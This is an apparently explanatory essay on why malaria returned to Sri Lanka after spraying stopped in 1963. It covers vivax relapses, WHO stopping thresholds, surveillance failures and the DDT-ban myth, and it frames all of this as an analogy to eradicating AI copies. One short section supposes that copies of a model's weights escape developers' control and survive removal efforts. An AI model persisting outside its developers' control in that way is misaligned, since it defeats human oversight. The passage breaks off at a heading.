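# How malaria and yaws returned after campaigns eased off near success, and what this suggests about surviving AI copies

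## What were the campaigns against malaria and yaws trying to do?

Recorded malaria cases in Sri Lanka rose from 17 in 1963 to more than half a million by 1969, according to *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* (Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth, 2014). Yaws, a disfiguring infection of the skin and bones, fell by more than 95% worldwide between 1950 and 1964 but was spreading again in parts of West and Central Africa in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Yaws* (Marks, Mitjà and colleagues, 2014).

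Both reversals followed mass campaigns under the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations. Spray teams fought malaria by coating the inside walls of houses with the insecticide DDT. Medical teams fought yaws by examining whole populations and injecting penicillin. The planners meant to finish the work and then stop spraying and injecting, and the biology of the two diseases partly explains why that looked reasonable.

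### How malaria spreads, and what spraying does

Parasites of the genus *Plasmodium* cause malaria, and they need two hosts, a person and a female *Anopheles* mosquito. *Measuring Malaria for Elimination* (Smith, Smith and Hay, 2009) describes the timing of this cycle. A mosquito picks up the parasite by biting an infectious person, but cannot pass it on until the parasite has developed inside the insect for 10 to 16 days. Most infected mosquitoes die before then, but those that survive can infect several people. In a person, the parasites first multiply in the liver and appear in the blood about 11 days after the bite. With *Plasmodium falciparum*, the most dangerous species, it takes another 8 to 10 days before that person can infect a mosquito. An untreated infection then lasts about 200 days on average.

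Malaria's weak point is the parasite's long development inside the mosquito, which means that only old mosquitoes transmit the disease, as the British malariologist George Macdonald showed mathematically in the 1950s. Many *Anopheles* rest on indoor walls after feeding, and indoor residual spraying kills them there by coating the walls with a long-lasting insecticide. As a result, fewer mosquitoes live long enough to pick up the parasite, fewer of the infected ones live until they can transmit it, and those that do give fewer infectious bites. Spraying does not cure people who already carry the parasite. They stay infected until the infection ends on its own or a drug clears it, so the spray teams have to keep transmission down for longer than the infections last.

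*Plasmodium vivax*, the main species outside Africa, can outlast them. Some vivax parasites go dormant in the liver, usually for three weeks to a year and exceptionally for longer, according to WHO's standard list of malaria terms (2025). When they become active, the person falls ill and can infect mosquitoes again without any new bite, which is called a relapse. A district could therefore go a whole season without one infectious bite and still have new cases the next year. *Frequent and genetically diverse Plasmodium vivax relapses contribute to malaria transmission* (2026) gives an estimate that relapses account for 80–90% of vivax infections in some areas. Blood tests come back negative during the dormant period because the blood contains no parasites. Only two drugs, primaquine and tafenoquine, kill the dormant stage, and both can harm people with a common inherited enzyme deficiency.

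### How yaws spreads

Yaws spreads by direct skin contact rather than by mosquitoes. The bacterium, a close relative of the one that causes syphilis, often enters through a cut on the lower leg, and it spreads mostly among children aged 2 to 15 in poor villages in warm, humid places. In the mid-20th century, yaws affected about 50 million people in at least 90 countries.

Marks and colleagues describe the course of yaws. About three weeks after infection, a lump appears on the skin and may break down into an ulcer. It can heal without treatment in three to six months, but within a month or two the bacteria may spread through the body and cause more sores and painful swelling of the bones. These early sores are infectious, and a patient can pass the disease on for up to 12 to 18 months. An untreated infection may then become latent, meaning the person has no symptoms and only a blood test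 can detect it. Latent yaws can flare up again, usually within five years and rarely after as long as ten, and the new sores extend how long the patient can infect others. In the past, up to a tenth of untreated patients developed the late stage, which is not infectious but destroys bone and cartilage, sometimes in the face.

One injection of long-acting penicillin cures yaws, and the bacterium has shown no resistance to it after more than half a century of use. The bacterium also dies quickly outside the body, and researchers have no evidence that people catch yaws from animals. In theory, this made yaws an easier target than malaria. The main difficulty was latent cases, which health workers would miss if they looked only at people's skin.

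### The reproduction number

An infection's reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that each infection causes. Suppose 100 people carry a disease. If R is 0.5, they infect 50 others, who infect 25, and the seventh round brings less than one new case on average. If R is 2, they infect 200 others, who infect 400, and the seventh round brings 12,800 new cases.

The basic reproduction number, R0, describes a population with no immunity and no control measures. With measures in force the number is lower, and Smith and colleagues write it as RC. For malaria they give R0, in its simplest form, as

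R0 = m a² b c pⁿ / (r × −ln p)

Here m is the number of mosquitoes per person, a the number of times a mosquito bites people each day, b the share of infectious bites that infect a person, and c the share of bites on infectious people that infect the mosquito. A mosquito survives each day with probability p, the parasite needs n days to develop inside the mosquito, and a person stays infectious for 1/r days.

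Transmission in the formula is proportional to the number of mosquitoes, so halving their number only halves transmission. But the daily chance of survival is raised to the power n, the number of days the parasite takes to develop. If n is 12, a mosquito with a 90% chance of surviving each day has a 28% chance of living through the parasite's development. If insecticide cuts the daily chance to 70%, that 28% falls to 1.4%. The mosquitoes that do survive also have less time left to infect people, so in total transmission drops about 70-fold. This was a strong argument for DDT, and such a drop would have been more than enough in many countries, but not everywhere. Among 121 African populations, some had an estimated R0 of 1,000 or more, and a 70-fold cut from 1,000 still leaves about 14.

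Spraying changes p only while the insecticide lasts. When the spraying ends, R climbs back towards R0.

### Control, elimination, eradication

Control, elimination and eradication are different endpoints, and they differ in what a country may stop doing after reaching them. In WHO's current definitions, control means reducing a disease to a locally acceptable level through measures that must continue. Elimination means ending local transmission in one country or region. There are then no indigenous cases (infections acquired inside the area), but travellers may still bring in imported ones, and the country must keep up measures to prevent the disease's return. Eradication means permanently reducing cases worldwide to zero, and only then can all the work end.

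People in the 1950s used "eradication" more loosely than WHO does now. *How absolute is zero?* (Cohen, Moonen and colleagues, 2010) traces the arguments over what it meant. One writer held that a disease was not eradicated while a single member of the pathogen species survived. Another counted a disease as eradicated once it stopped being an important public health problem. Many spoke of eradicating malaria from a single country, which others thought a contradiction because the infection could always come back over the border. "Elimination" in its present sense entered official use only in 1982. Sri Lanka's "eradication" programme, which began in 1958, was therefore aiming for what WHO would now call elimination.

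Resurgence also needs a definition, because malaria rises and falls from year to year anyway. In *Malaria resurgence*, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012) count only a rising trend that lasts more than one year or season and follows a period in which control measures had reduced malaria. They regard it as a return towards the level determined by R0. The climate, mosquitoes and poverty that kept malaria common are usually still there after spraying stops.

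### The Global Malaria Eradication Programme

WHO's member states approved the Global Malaria Eradication Programme at the World Health Assembly in 1955. Much of the thinking behind it came from Greece, where DDT had almost completely stopped transmission in some areas. The planners concluded that a country that interrupted transmission completely for a few years could then stop spraying without malaria returning. In 1951, malariologists in Greece also found mosquitoes that resisted DDT, and supporters of eradication argued that the world should act quickly, while its best weapon still worked. They also expected a short campaign to cost less in the long run than controlling malaria indefinitely.

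The plan for three years of intensive spraying came partly from a calculation of how quickly infections would die out. Before antibiotics, doctors had treated syphilis of the nervous system by giving patients malaria, and their records showed how long an untreated infection lasts. If nobody caught malaria any more, the share of people carrying the parasite should fall by about 80% a year, to under 1% of its starting value after three years. The calculation fits badly where people carry several overlapping infections, as in much of Africa. In a pilot project at Pare-Taveta, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania, the share was still falling after three and a half years, but more slowly than the plan required, and the managers stopped spraying. The calculation also doesn't account for the relapses of vivax malaria.

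WHO's expert committee on malaria divided the work into phases. In the preparatory phase, a country mapped its malarious areas and hired staff. In the attack phase, teams sprayed every house in those areas. In the consolidation phase, surveillance replaced general spraying. Health workers tested people with fever, went out to look for more cases, and tried to treat each one before it could spread. After three years without an indigenous case, the area counted as free of malaria and entered the maintenance phase, in which the ordinary health service kept watch until the rest of the world had eliminated malaria too.

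*Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes how the committee set the rule for moving from attack to consolidation. The committee at first advised only that the search for cases should intensify as their number fell to "manageable proportions". Campaign managers found this too vague and asked for figures. The committee gave them some, including a limit of 0.5 cases per 1,000 people a year, which it later tightened to 0.1. It also insisted that local experience should guide the decision, but the managers quickly treated the figures as thresholds. At the 0.5 limit, a country of 10 million people could stop general spraying with 5,000 known cases a year and count on surveillance to deal with them. Yet in the mid-1950s, Nájera and colleagues write, nobody had a clear idea of how to organise a surveillance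 system that could find the last cases.

All this work had to meet the standard the committee set in 1956, when it defined eradication as ending transmission and removing the reservoir of infectious people in "a campaign limited in time", carried out so perfectly that "when it comes to an end, there is no resumption of transmission". This standard is awkward because a country can find out whether it has met it only by stopping the campaign and waiting.

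Critics in 1955 doubted that the plan could work in regions with poor roads and hardly any health services. They also warned that protected people would lose their immunity and be in greater danger if the protection lapsed. Nobody knew what to do about tropical Africa, and the programme in effect left most of it out. By 1964 it covered about 3% of the Africans at risk. Elsewhere the planners were very confident. A regional director of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, told its board in 1955 that control was "a primitive technique". The planners assumed they already knew all they needed to, so they saw more research as unnecessary and local changes to the plan as a threat to discipline. Countries dropped older methods such as draining marshes, and international money went only to governments that accepted both the goal and the prescribed methods.

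Sixteen years earlier, in 1939, the American malariologist Mark Boyd had taken the opposite view, writing that malaria control "should not be a campaign, it should be a policy". He thought "spasmodic effort" could neither achieve nor maintain control, and that a country needed a workable programme it could sustain for many years. Nájera and colleagues present this as the prevailing opinion in public health at the time, before DDT changed what seemed possible.

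Boyd and the committee disagreed about what would be left when the spraying stopped. If no parasites remain in a country and few arrive from abroad, most of the work can end, because even with a high R0 there is almost nothing to multiply. But if some remain, R rises above 1 again as the insecticide wears off, and cases grow. The record up to 1969 partly supports both views. *Essential guidance on malaria elimination in its history* (Baird, 2019) reports that by then transmission had ended in places that were home to 0.7 billion of the 1.8 billion people who had lived with malaria in 1955. That was a very large success, but most of the shrinkage in malaria's range came in areas that already had well-functioning control programmes, which fits Boyd's view better than the committee's. In 1969 the World Health Assembly kept eradication as the ultimate goal and accepted control as a valid step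 wherever eradication did not yet seem feasible.

### Surviving copies of an AI model

The question of when a search can safely stop also arises for artificial intelligence. A trained AI model consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. Suppose a model's developers lose control of some copies, and they or a government then try to remove them all. A surviving copy is any set of weights still outside the developers' control after that attempt, whether it is running or in storage.

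## How did Sri Lanka go from 17 malaria cases to half a million in six years?

### The epidemic of 1934–35

Malaria in Sri Lanka (Ceylon until 1972) depended on rain. Its main carrier there, the mosquito *Anopheles culicifacies*, breeds in clear, still, sunlit water. In the dry zone, which covers the north, east and south-east of the island, pools formed every rainy season and people caught malaria year after year. In the wet south-west, steady rain usually flushed out the rivers and streams. When drought shrank the rivers into strings of pools, malaria spread among people with little immunity to it. *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka* (Abeyasinghe, Galappaththy and colleagues, 2012) reports that epidemics came every three to five years.

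The worst epidemic followed the drought of 1934. It infected about 5 million people and killed about 80,000, according to *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* (Wijesundere and Ramasamy, 2017). Almost half of the babies born during the epidemic died of malaria. In the North Central Province, the death rate reached 87.5 per 1,000 people in 1935. Plantation workers who had lost their jobs in the economic depression went to the dry zone to look for work, fell ill, and probably carried the parasite home. Many of the politicians who led the country after independence had helped with the relief work, and they campaigned for publicly funded health care for everyone, according to The Hindu.

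### DDT and the first halt to spraying

The first DDT teams started work in November 1945 around Kekirawa, in the dry zone, and by 1947 spraying had spread to other parts of the country. Malaria cases fell 97%, from 413 per 1,000 people in 1946 to 11 in 1953, according to WHO's *Sri Lanka free of malaria* (2017), a case study published with the health ministry. Wisden, Hewadikaram and colleagues report in *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases* (2024) that transmission stopped in the wet and intermediate zones.

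Officials then cut back the spraying for the first time. Abeyasinghe and colleagues date the cut to 1954, while WHO's case study reports that spraying stopped in many regions in 1955. Cases were falling, and other countries were reporting mosquitoes that resisted DDT. Cost may also have been a reason, since malaria control had at times taken up as much as two thirds of the public health budget. The search for cases continued, and "vigilance units" investigated infections in areas that seemed clear. Malaria rose anyway, and spraying quickly resumed.

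So officials had evidence from Sri Lanka itself, almost a decade before 1963, that malaria could return soon after spraying eased. They had also seen that resuming spraying quickly could push it down again. Cases fell from more than 10,000 in 1957 to 1,037 in 1958. That experience may have made easing spraying a second time look less risky than it was.

### The eradication programme

The government adopted WHO's eradication plan in 1957 and started the programme in 1958. It skipped the preparatory phase because it already had the staff and organisation. The dry zone entered the attack phase, with full spraying. The intermediate and wet zones went straight into consolidation because nobody had found active transmission there.

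Karunaweera and colleagues list several advantages Sri Lanka had against malaria. It is an island with one main malaria mosquito, which rests inside houses after feeding and is not very efficient at spreading the parasite. The postal service could carry a blood slide from anywhere in the country to the central laboratory within 24 hours. In May 1960 health workers tested a fifth of the country's infants and found no malaria. Any infection in an infant must be recent, so this was an early sign that transmission had stopped or nearly stopped. From April 1961 the law required doctors to report every case.

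Sri Lanka recorded 17 malaria cases in 1963, six caught in the country and 11 caught abroad. That April, the campaign stopped spraying except in a barrier around jungle areas. New cases appeared within months, and teams sprayed the affected places again. Wijesundere and Ramasamy write that the country still moved formally into the consolidation phase in 1964 and disbanded many of its spray teams. Wisden and colleagues date the end of spraying to 1964, probably because of this formal change.

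### The test that Sri Lanka passed

WHO's expert committee gave campaign managers three indicators for ending general spraying. One was the limit of 0.5 cases per 1,000 people a year, later lowered to 0.1. According to Nájera and colleagues, the other two were that health workers should take blood from more than 10% of the people in malarious areas each year, and that fewer than 5% of the blood slides should contain parasites. Karunaweera and colleagues give the share of people to be tested as 5–10%.

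How WHO staffed the programme helps to explain why managers turned this guidance into pass marks. Until the 1950s malariologists had been field scientists who worked out what drove malaria in a particular place. The eradication programme made them administrators of very large organisations. It also considered the experience of older malariologists unnecessary, or even harmful if they kept adapting the plan to local conditions, and preferred to hire younger people and train them in WHO centres. Managers with that training had a plan to follow and little experience to judge it by, so they must have welcomed a number they could use to decide when to stop.

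The malarious part of Sri Lanka had about 5 million inhabitants, so a limit of 0.5 cases per 1,000 people allowed 2,500 cases a year, and the stricter limit of 0.1 allowed 500. Sri Lanka had 17 cases, almost 30 times fewer than the stricter limit allowed. It also tested more people than WHO asked for. Any country that met these first two conditions automatically met the third. Testing 10% of 5 million people produces 500,000 slides, and even 2,500 cases among them would be only 0.5% positive, a tenth of what the third indicator allowed.

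The test didn't account for geography. A national testing rate of 10% could mean a lot of testing near clinics and hardly any in the jungle. Suppose five people in a remote hamlet carry the parasite, and health workers test a random tenth of the whole population each year. The chance of missing all five in a given year is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Testing people with fever improves the odds wherever patients can reach a clinic, but it doesn't help in a hamlet that no health worker visits. Blood tests also missed dormant vivax infections. WHO's case study lists undetected cases in scattered jungle areas among the reasons for the later resurgence.

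A more basic problem was that the indicators measured malaria while spraying was still suppressing it. The decision to stop depended on what R would be afterwards, which a low case count could not show. The only direct evidence came from the two periods when spraying had eased, 1954–55 and the months after April 1963, and cases rose in both.

The indicators also set a limit on yearly cases but not on their growth, so cases could rise from 17 to 499 a year, almost thirtyfold, without the country failing the test. Nájera and colleagues write that the surveillance system did not react to four years of clear deterioration between 1963 and 1967, and that it took no account of 30 years of accumulated knowledge about when epidemics tended to come. Teams did spray again around some of the new cases in 1963, but general spraying did not return until the epidemic was under way.

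### Did anyone declare victory?

Sri Lanka moved to a new phase of its eradication campaign, but apparently nobody officially announced that malaria was gone, since none of these histories records it. The country still had six indigenous cases in 1963, so it was at least three years away from a certificate of eradication, which also required an official investigation.

The Hindu reports that the health authorities expected to achieve eradication soon. *WHO 18th Session* (1965), a short notice in an Indian paediatrics journal, summarises a report by WHO's regional director for South-East Asia. The director called the fall in malaria the region's greatest health achievement of recent years, but warned that "the whole investment in malaria eradication may be lost" unless countries consolidated their results. The warning covered the whole region, where 643 million people lived in areas that had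 once been malarious, and Sri Lanka was only a small part of it. Still, it shows that the danger of stopping too early was known at the time.

Wijesundere and Ramasamy blame complacency and call the decision a disastrous mistake. That seems fair, although "complacency" can suggest that officials thought the job was finished. They had formally moved to a stage that required more searching than before, but the searching got less support. Bjorge, Brooks and colleagues (1986) reviewed a later American aid project in Sri Lanka in *Mid-Term Evaluation of the Project Loan and Grant Agreement*. They write that government support for surveillance and follow-up fell in the 1960s as malaria declined, and that the consolidation and maintenance phases never really took place. *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria*, a historical review, adds that many cases went unreported after the change of phase.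 The rise between 1964 and 1967 was therefore probably steeper than the official numbers showed.

### The epidemic of 1967–69

After general spraying stopped, clusters of malaria appeared and multiplied over the next three years. Wisden and colleagues report that these early clusters involved *Plasmodium falciparum* and a less common species, *Plasmodium malariae*. Between July and September 1967, the country recorded 800 cases, mostly of vivax malaria and mostly in new development projects and farming settlements in the dry and intermediate zones. This was far above the limit of 500 cases in a year, so the resurgence was now clear even by that fixed threshold.

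By then, vivax malaria had already reached places where large numbers of people gathered, including the gem-mining centre of Elahera and the religious centre of Kataragama. From there it spread to other population centres and finally through all the malarious parts of the country. The American magazine Science News covered the outbreak on 10 February 1968 in *Malaria Returns to Ceylon Amid Gem Strike* (1968). The epidemic grew to cover nearly three fifths of the island. Reported cases peaked at 538,000 in 1969, about one for every ten people living in the affected area. Researchers still disagree about how much of this to blame on the end of spraying and how much on drought, migration and other causes.

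The authorities brought back DDT and used it intensively from 1968 to 1972. They still aimed for eradication, and the subtitle of WHO's emergency scheme, *Plan A* (1968), described control of the epidemic as "a precursor to malaria eradication". But the recovery did not go as it had in the 1950s, when spraying resumed quickly and cases soon fell again. This time the country had disbanded many of its teams, and the infection was already widespread when general spraying returned. In 1969 scientists also confirmed that the main mosquito was becoming resistant to DDT.

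Spraying and renewed surveillance contained the epidemic but did not bring cases back down to anywhere near 17. In 1972 Sri Lanka formally returned to a policy of control, based on spraying, finding cases and treating them with chloroquine and primaquine. Around the same time, WHO's regional office published *Report on the assessment of the malaria eradication programme in Ceylon* (1972), a 229-page inquiry by three specialists, Visvalingam, Black and Bruce-Chwatt. The country still had about 400,000 cases in 1975, and it did not end local transmission until 2012.

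### Why the published figures differ

Figures for the size of the epidemic range from 500,000 to 1.5 million cases. The health service reported 538,000 cases in 1969, while Abeyasinghe and colleagues estimate 1.5 million for 1967 and 1968 together. Both could be right, since they cover different years and an estimate can include people who never had a blood test.

The 538,000 is the better figure to compare with the 17 cases of 1963, because both come from the Anti-Malaria Campaign's yearly counts of positive blood slides. Both are probably too low. Nobody knows how many infections the campaign missed in the jungle in 1963, so 17 is a minimum. If the true number had been 170, the increase would have been about 3,000-fold instead of 30,000-fold, but the epidemic would have been just as large.

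The figures for the DDT years mostly agree, although they look inconsistent because some sources give rates and others give totals. Sources give 413 cases per 1,000 people or 2.7 million cases for 1946, and 11 per 1,000 or 91,990 cases for 1953. Dividing the totals by the rates gives a population of about 6.5 million in 1946 and 8.4 million in 1953, which is roughly how many people lived on the island.

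The numbers for 1934–35 are harder to reconcile. WHO's case study reports that 1.5 million people caught malaria, while Abeyasinghe and colleagues give 5.5 million cases. *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño*, a study of Sri Lanka, gives 3 million, or 60% of the population. That implies a population of about 5 million, so 5.5 million cases is possible only if many people fell ill more than once and each attack was counted separately. The sources agree much more closely on deaths, at about 80,000.

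Malaria spread widely again in the 1960s, but it killed far fewer people than in 1934–35. Wijesundere and Ramasamy report five malaria deaths in 1969, while Wisden and colleagues report 58 in the whole epidemic. The two counts may cover different periods, and neither source explains the difference. Even 58 deaths would be about one for every 9,000 cases reported in 1969. In 1934–35, malaria killed about one in 60 of those infected, if the estimate of 5 million infections is right. Vivax malaria, which is much less deadly than falciparum, caused at least 90% of the cases in the later epidemic, and by then patients throughout the country could get free chloroquine.

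### The World Health Assembly changes its strategy

The epidemic embarrassed WHO because Sri Lanka had been one of its showpieces. Nájera and colleagues write that the country had served as a model for training malariologists and that the epidemic "undoubtedly influenced" the World Health Assembly in 1969.

It can't have been the only influence. In 1967, when the Sri Lankan outbreak was only beginning, the Assembly had already asked for a review of the global strategy because more and more areas were going back from the consolidation phase to the attack phase. Money was also short. The United States, which had provided more than 85% of WHO's special fund for malaria, stopped contributing in 1963.

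Sri Lanka's failure was harder to explain away than most. Supporters of eradication could blame slow progress elsewhere on bad roads, missing health services or careless spraying. But Sri Lanka had good communications, free clinics and a long-established malaria service, and it had comfortably met every threshold. Since malaria came back even there, applying the same plan more strictly was unlikely to be enough in countries with fewer of these advantages.

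The World Health Assembly's *Re-examination of the Global Strategy of Malaria Eradication* (1969) accepted control as a step towards eradication. The resolution is dated 24 July 1969, the year Sri Lanka's reported cases peaked. UNICEF and other large agencies then moved their support from malaria to general health programmes, so countries that took up control had less outside money for it.

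## What caused the Sri Lankan epidemic?

Histories of the epidemic largely agree on a list of causes. WHO's case study names eight, including the early end of spraying and a shortage of money, but does not rank them. Karunaweera and colleagues say that the exact reason is unclear, that very few documents from the period survive, and that nobody preserved parasites or mosquitoes for later study. Judging how much each cause mattered therefore depends mostly on timing and on comparisons with other periods in Sri Lanka.

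### The end of spraying

Malaria rose after both cuts in spraying, in 1954–55 and in 1963. For later years, Bjorge and colleagues plotted insecticide use in Sri Lanka against recorded malaria and found that cases rose when use fell, and vice versa. Officials usually order more spraying when malaria is getting worse, which would tend to produce the opposite pattern, so the graph is good evidence that spraying suppressed the disease.

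According to *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria*, officials stopped using DDT to keep mosquitoes from becoming resistant to it. The worry was reasonable, but stopping left the country relying on surveillance.

Ending spraying in 1963 let malaria spread more easily, but it can't be the whole explanation. There also had to be parasites left to spread, and the end of spraying doesn't explain why the outbreaks came four years later, in 1967.

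### Parasites left in the jungle

Sri Lanka still had six indigenous cases in 1963, after five years of full spraying in the dry zone, so the campaign had not ended transmission everywhere. Transmission most likely continued in the jungle, the main habitat of the mosquito *Anopheles culicifacies*. The campaign kept spraying around jungle areas when it stopped elsewhere. Health workers had trouble reaching people who cleared patches of deep forest to farm. Wisden and colleagues write that the vivax cases of 1967 probably came from a previously unknown reservoir of infection.

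Dormant parasites alone could hardly have kept malaria going from 1963 to 1967, because vivax relapses usually come within a year. Either malaria kept spreading at a low level during those years, or travellers brought the parasite back. Both are possible, since 11 of the 17 cases in 1963 were imported. Genetic tests might have distinguished them if anyone had kept samples.

### Gem miners and settlers

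Infection in a remote hamlet stays local if few people come and go. *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño* reports that in late 1967 and 1968 people were clearing forest for farms, digging for gems and settling in malarious areas under government programmes. Abandoned gem pits filled with water and became breeding sites.

Abeyesundere's *The Importance of Control of Malaria in the Mahaweli Development Project* uses a later irrigation scheme to explain how settlement raises the risk of malaria. The main malaria-carrying mosquito prefers to bite animals. When settlers clear the jungle, the animals leave and the mosquitoes bite people instead. Many settlers come from places with little malaria, so they have little immunity and fall more seriously ill.

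Miners at Elahera and pilgrims at Kataragama who caught malaria could carry it home, which helps explain how a few clusters spread through the whole dry zone within two years. The 1968 headline in Science News already linked the epidemic to gem mining. But miners and pilgrims could only spread parasites that were already there, and they would have infected far fewer mosquitoes if the region's houses had been freshly sprayed.

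### Why dry years breed more mosquitoes

Dry years matter most in the wetter areas, where the rivers usually flow too fast for the main mosquito's larvae. When the rain fails, the rivers drop and leave pools among the sand and rocks of their beds, where larvae can develop undisturbed.

Palmer (2016), in *The ban of DDT did not cause millions to die from malaria*, quotes an account of the 1934 drought. Experienced officials predicted more fever because the skies were cloudless in April and May. The epidemic ended only when normal rains refilled the rivers in late 1935.

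Engineers accidentally reproduced the effect in 1976, when they diverted the Mahaweli, the island's largest river, at Polgolla. The river bed downstream then broke up into pools in dry periods, and places with little or no malaria suddenly had epidemics. Abeyesundere reports that the authorities solved the problem by releasing a surge of water for three to four hours once a week, which destroyed the larvae. This is strong evidence that the pools themselves matter, because changing the flow of one river was enough to bring malaria.

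The evidence about the weather in 1967 is weaker. WHO's case study lists "abnormal climatic conditions" without describing them. Where malaria spread is also evidence against drought as the main cause. In 1934–35 it spread into parts of the wet zone that normally had little malaria. In 1967–69 it covered the entire dry zone and much of the intermediate zone, but the wet zone had only local outbreaks. This looks more like malaria returning to areas where it had been common than like an epidemic caused by drought.

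An epidemic was due around that time, however. *Epochal changes* lists 14 that began between 1877 and 1945, or about one every five years. At that pace, others would have begun around 1950, 1955, 1961 and 1966. No major epidemic came until 1967, although a statistical test in the study detects a small rise in 1956–57, soon after the first cut in spraying. Unless the weather was unfavourable to malaria for two decades, DDT was preventing epidemics that the climate would otherwise have brought. *Malaria in the Maha Oya Basin* (Rajendram and Jayewickreme, 1951) had already reported that house spraying controlled epidemic malaria in the river basins with the worst history of it.

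Forecasters could not have relied on El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that affects Sri Lanka's rainfall. Before 1928, epidemics began in seven of 16 El Niño years and in only two of 42 other years. But between 1928 and 1980, only one epidemic in seven coincided with El Niño.

Weather therefore probably helped to decide when malaria took off, but it had not been enough to cause a major epidemic while spraying continued.

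### Lost immunity and lost money

People who catch malaria repeatedly develop partial immunity, which fades when they stop catching it. By 1967, Sri Lankans under 20 had grown up with far less malaria than their parents. Something similar had happened, to a lesser degree, before the 1934 epidemic. According to the account Palmer quotes, malaria had receded in the preceding years, so more babies had escaped infection and more children lacked immunity.

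Loss of immunity can also speed up transmission. Wijesundere and Ramasamy describe settlers from the hills who caught malaria in the 1980s and developed very high numbers of parasites in their blood, which helped to spread the disease. Low immunity probably made the 1960s epidemic faster and larger too, but it can't explain how the epidemic began, because people without immunity still need a source of infection. Any successful campaign also lowers immunity, and a country can avoid this only by leaving people exposed to malaria.

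The role of funding is harder to assess. American contributions, which had supplied most of WHO's malaria fund, ended in 1963, and Nájera and colleagues write that this considerably reduced the technical help WHO could give to countries. Sri Lanka stopped general spraying in the same year, but the eradication plan had always included that step and Sri Lanka had met WHO's conditions for taking it, so the timing alone doesn't show that the loss of funding was the reason.

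The loss of American money more likely mattered afterwards, when the country needed trained people to find cases and later needed to resume spraying quickly. How much of the money would have gone to Sri Lanka is unclear. The government was also giving surveillance less support as malaria declined, so it caused some of the shortage itself. Bringing malaria back under control was expensive. Bjorge and colleagues report that from 1978 the American government provided $25.5 million in loans and $3 million in grants, and that almost all of the first $16 million went on insecticide.

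### Relapses and the shorter drug course

By WHO's count, *Plasmodium vivax* caused about 99.9% of the infections in the epidemic. Since the 1950s, doctors in Sri Lanka had given patients 15 mg of primaquine a day for 14 days to kill the dormant parasites, which chloroquine leaves alive. The authorities then cut the course to five days, which at the same daily dose reduced the total from 210 mg to 75 mg. A patient could feel well after either course, but dormant parasites were more likely to survive the shorter one and cause a relapse.

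According to WHO's case study, such relapses probably caused the later peaks. The date of the change is unclear, although Abeyesundere describes five-day treatment as still standard in the programme that began in 1977. The shorter course explains the slow recovery after 1969 better than the rise before it, because relapses follow earlier infections and there were few of those in the mid-1960s.

Sri Lanka's eventual success is further evidence that the full course matters. Vivax is usually the last species to disappear from a country, but in Sri Lanka transmission of both vivax and falciparum ended in 2012. WHO's case study suggests this was partly because health workers watched patients take their primaquine.

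### Did a ban on DDT cause the epidemic?

A popular account blames environmentalists for the epidemic. The New American, a conservative US magazine, writes that malaria in Sri Lanka fell to 17 cases, then rose back to 2.5 million after international organisations banned DDT. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rachel Carson’s legacy nothing to celebrate* cites Sri Lanka as evidence of deaths during a "30-year DDT ban". Carson was the American writer whose book *Silent Spring* (1962) warned that the overuse of pesticides was harming wildlife.

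The order of events rules this explanation out:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1954–55 | Sri Lanka cuts back DDT spraying, malaria rises, and spraying resumes |
| 1962 | Carson publishes *Silent Spring* |
| April 1963 | Sri Lanka stops general spraying |
| 1967 | Outbreaks of vivax malaria begin the epidemic |
| 1968–72 | Sri Lanka uses DDT intensively again |
| 1969 | Scientists confirm that the main mosquito is becoming resistant to DDT |
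| 1972 | The United States bans DDT in agriculture |
| 1977 | Malathion replaces DDT throughout Sri Lanka |

Sri Lanka stopped general spraying nine years before the American ban on DDT, which applied to farming and made an exception for public health. Palmer adds that international rules still allow DDT against malaria and that manufacturers never stopped producing it. The epidemic led Sri Lanka to resume using DDT, which it gave up in 1977 because of resistance. Nearly a decade later, Bjorge and colleagues, working for the US government's aid agency, still described it as having been "the ideal insecticide" for house spraying.

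*Silent Spring* appeared a year before the spraying stopped, so it could have influenced the decision. But WHO's plan had called for a limited period of spraying since 1956, and Sri Lanka had first cut back even earlier. A 2016 editorial in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, still presented the DDT explanation as one side of an open dispute, although it dated DDT's fall from favour to the 1970s.

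Some defenders of DDT are more careful. Indur Goklany writes only that Sri Lanka stopped spraying in 1964 and that malaria had returned by 1969. That is roughly right, but his figure of 2.5 million cases is well above even the highest medical estimate of 1.5 million. In *DDT works* (Prospect, 2008), Roger Bate of the campaign group Africa Fighting Malaria argues that opposition to DDT has caused millions of deaths worldwide, but he does not blame Carson for the campaign that followed her death in 1964.

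Critics of the DDT-ban story often blame resistance instead. In the British magazine *Prospect*, John Quiggin and Tim Lambert argue that heavy use of DDT on farms bred resistant mosquitoes. Lambert also accuses Goklany of ignoring resistance in a post reproduced in *Historic Deltoid* (2018). *Progress towards elimination* (Galappaththy et al., 2012) also lists emerging resistance among the causes of the epidemic.

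DDT resistance can't have started the epidemic. Wisden and colleagues report that the campaign's own tests in 1967 and 1968 still found DDT effective, and that four centres had detected resistance by the start of 1969. By then malaria was already widespread. Resistance made the epidemic harder to reverse, and they connect resistance with the new rise in cases in 1974–75.

### What started the epidemic and what let it grow

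The resurgence started in 1963, when the country stopped spraying while some people still carried the parasite. Poor surveillance then let it grow for four years. Karunaweera and colleagues write that mosquito numbers rose along with cases, and WHO's case study lists weaker monitoring of breeding sites among the failures. Health workers could therefore have noticed the problem while it was still small by tracking either cases or mosquitoes. From 1967, gem mining, settlement and perhaps the weather spread malaria faster, and the country no longer had enough spray teams to respond quickly.

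The case counts suggest that the gem rush and the weather may have brought the epidemic forward by about two years, but that without a return to spraying it would probably have come anyway. The 800 cases recorded between July and September 1967 correspond to about 3,200 a year. Cases had therefore grown from 17 to 3,200 a year in four years, or nearly fourfold a year. They then grew about 13-fold a year for two years, reaching 538,000. At the earlier rate, they would have passed half a million in about 1971. This estimate is crude, because epidemics don't grow at a constant rate and health workers probably missed a larger share of cases before the alarm than after it.

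### Would continued spraying have prevented it?

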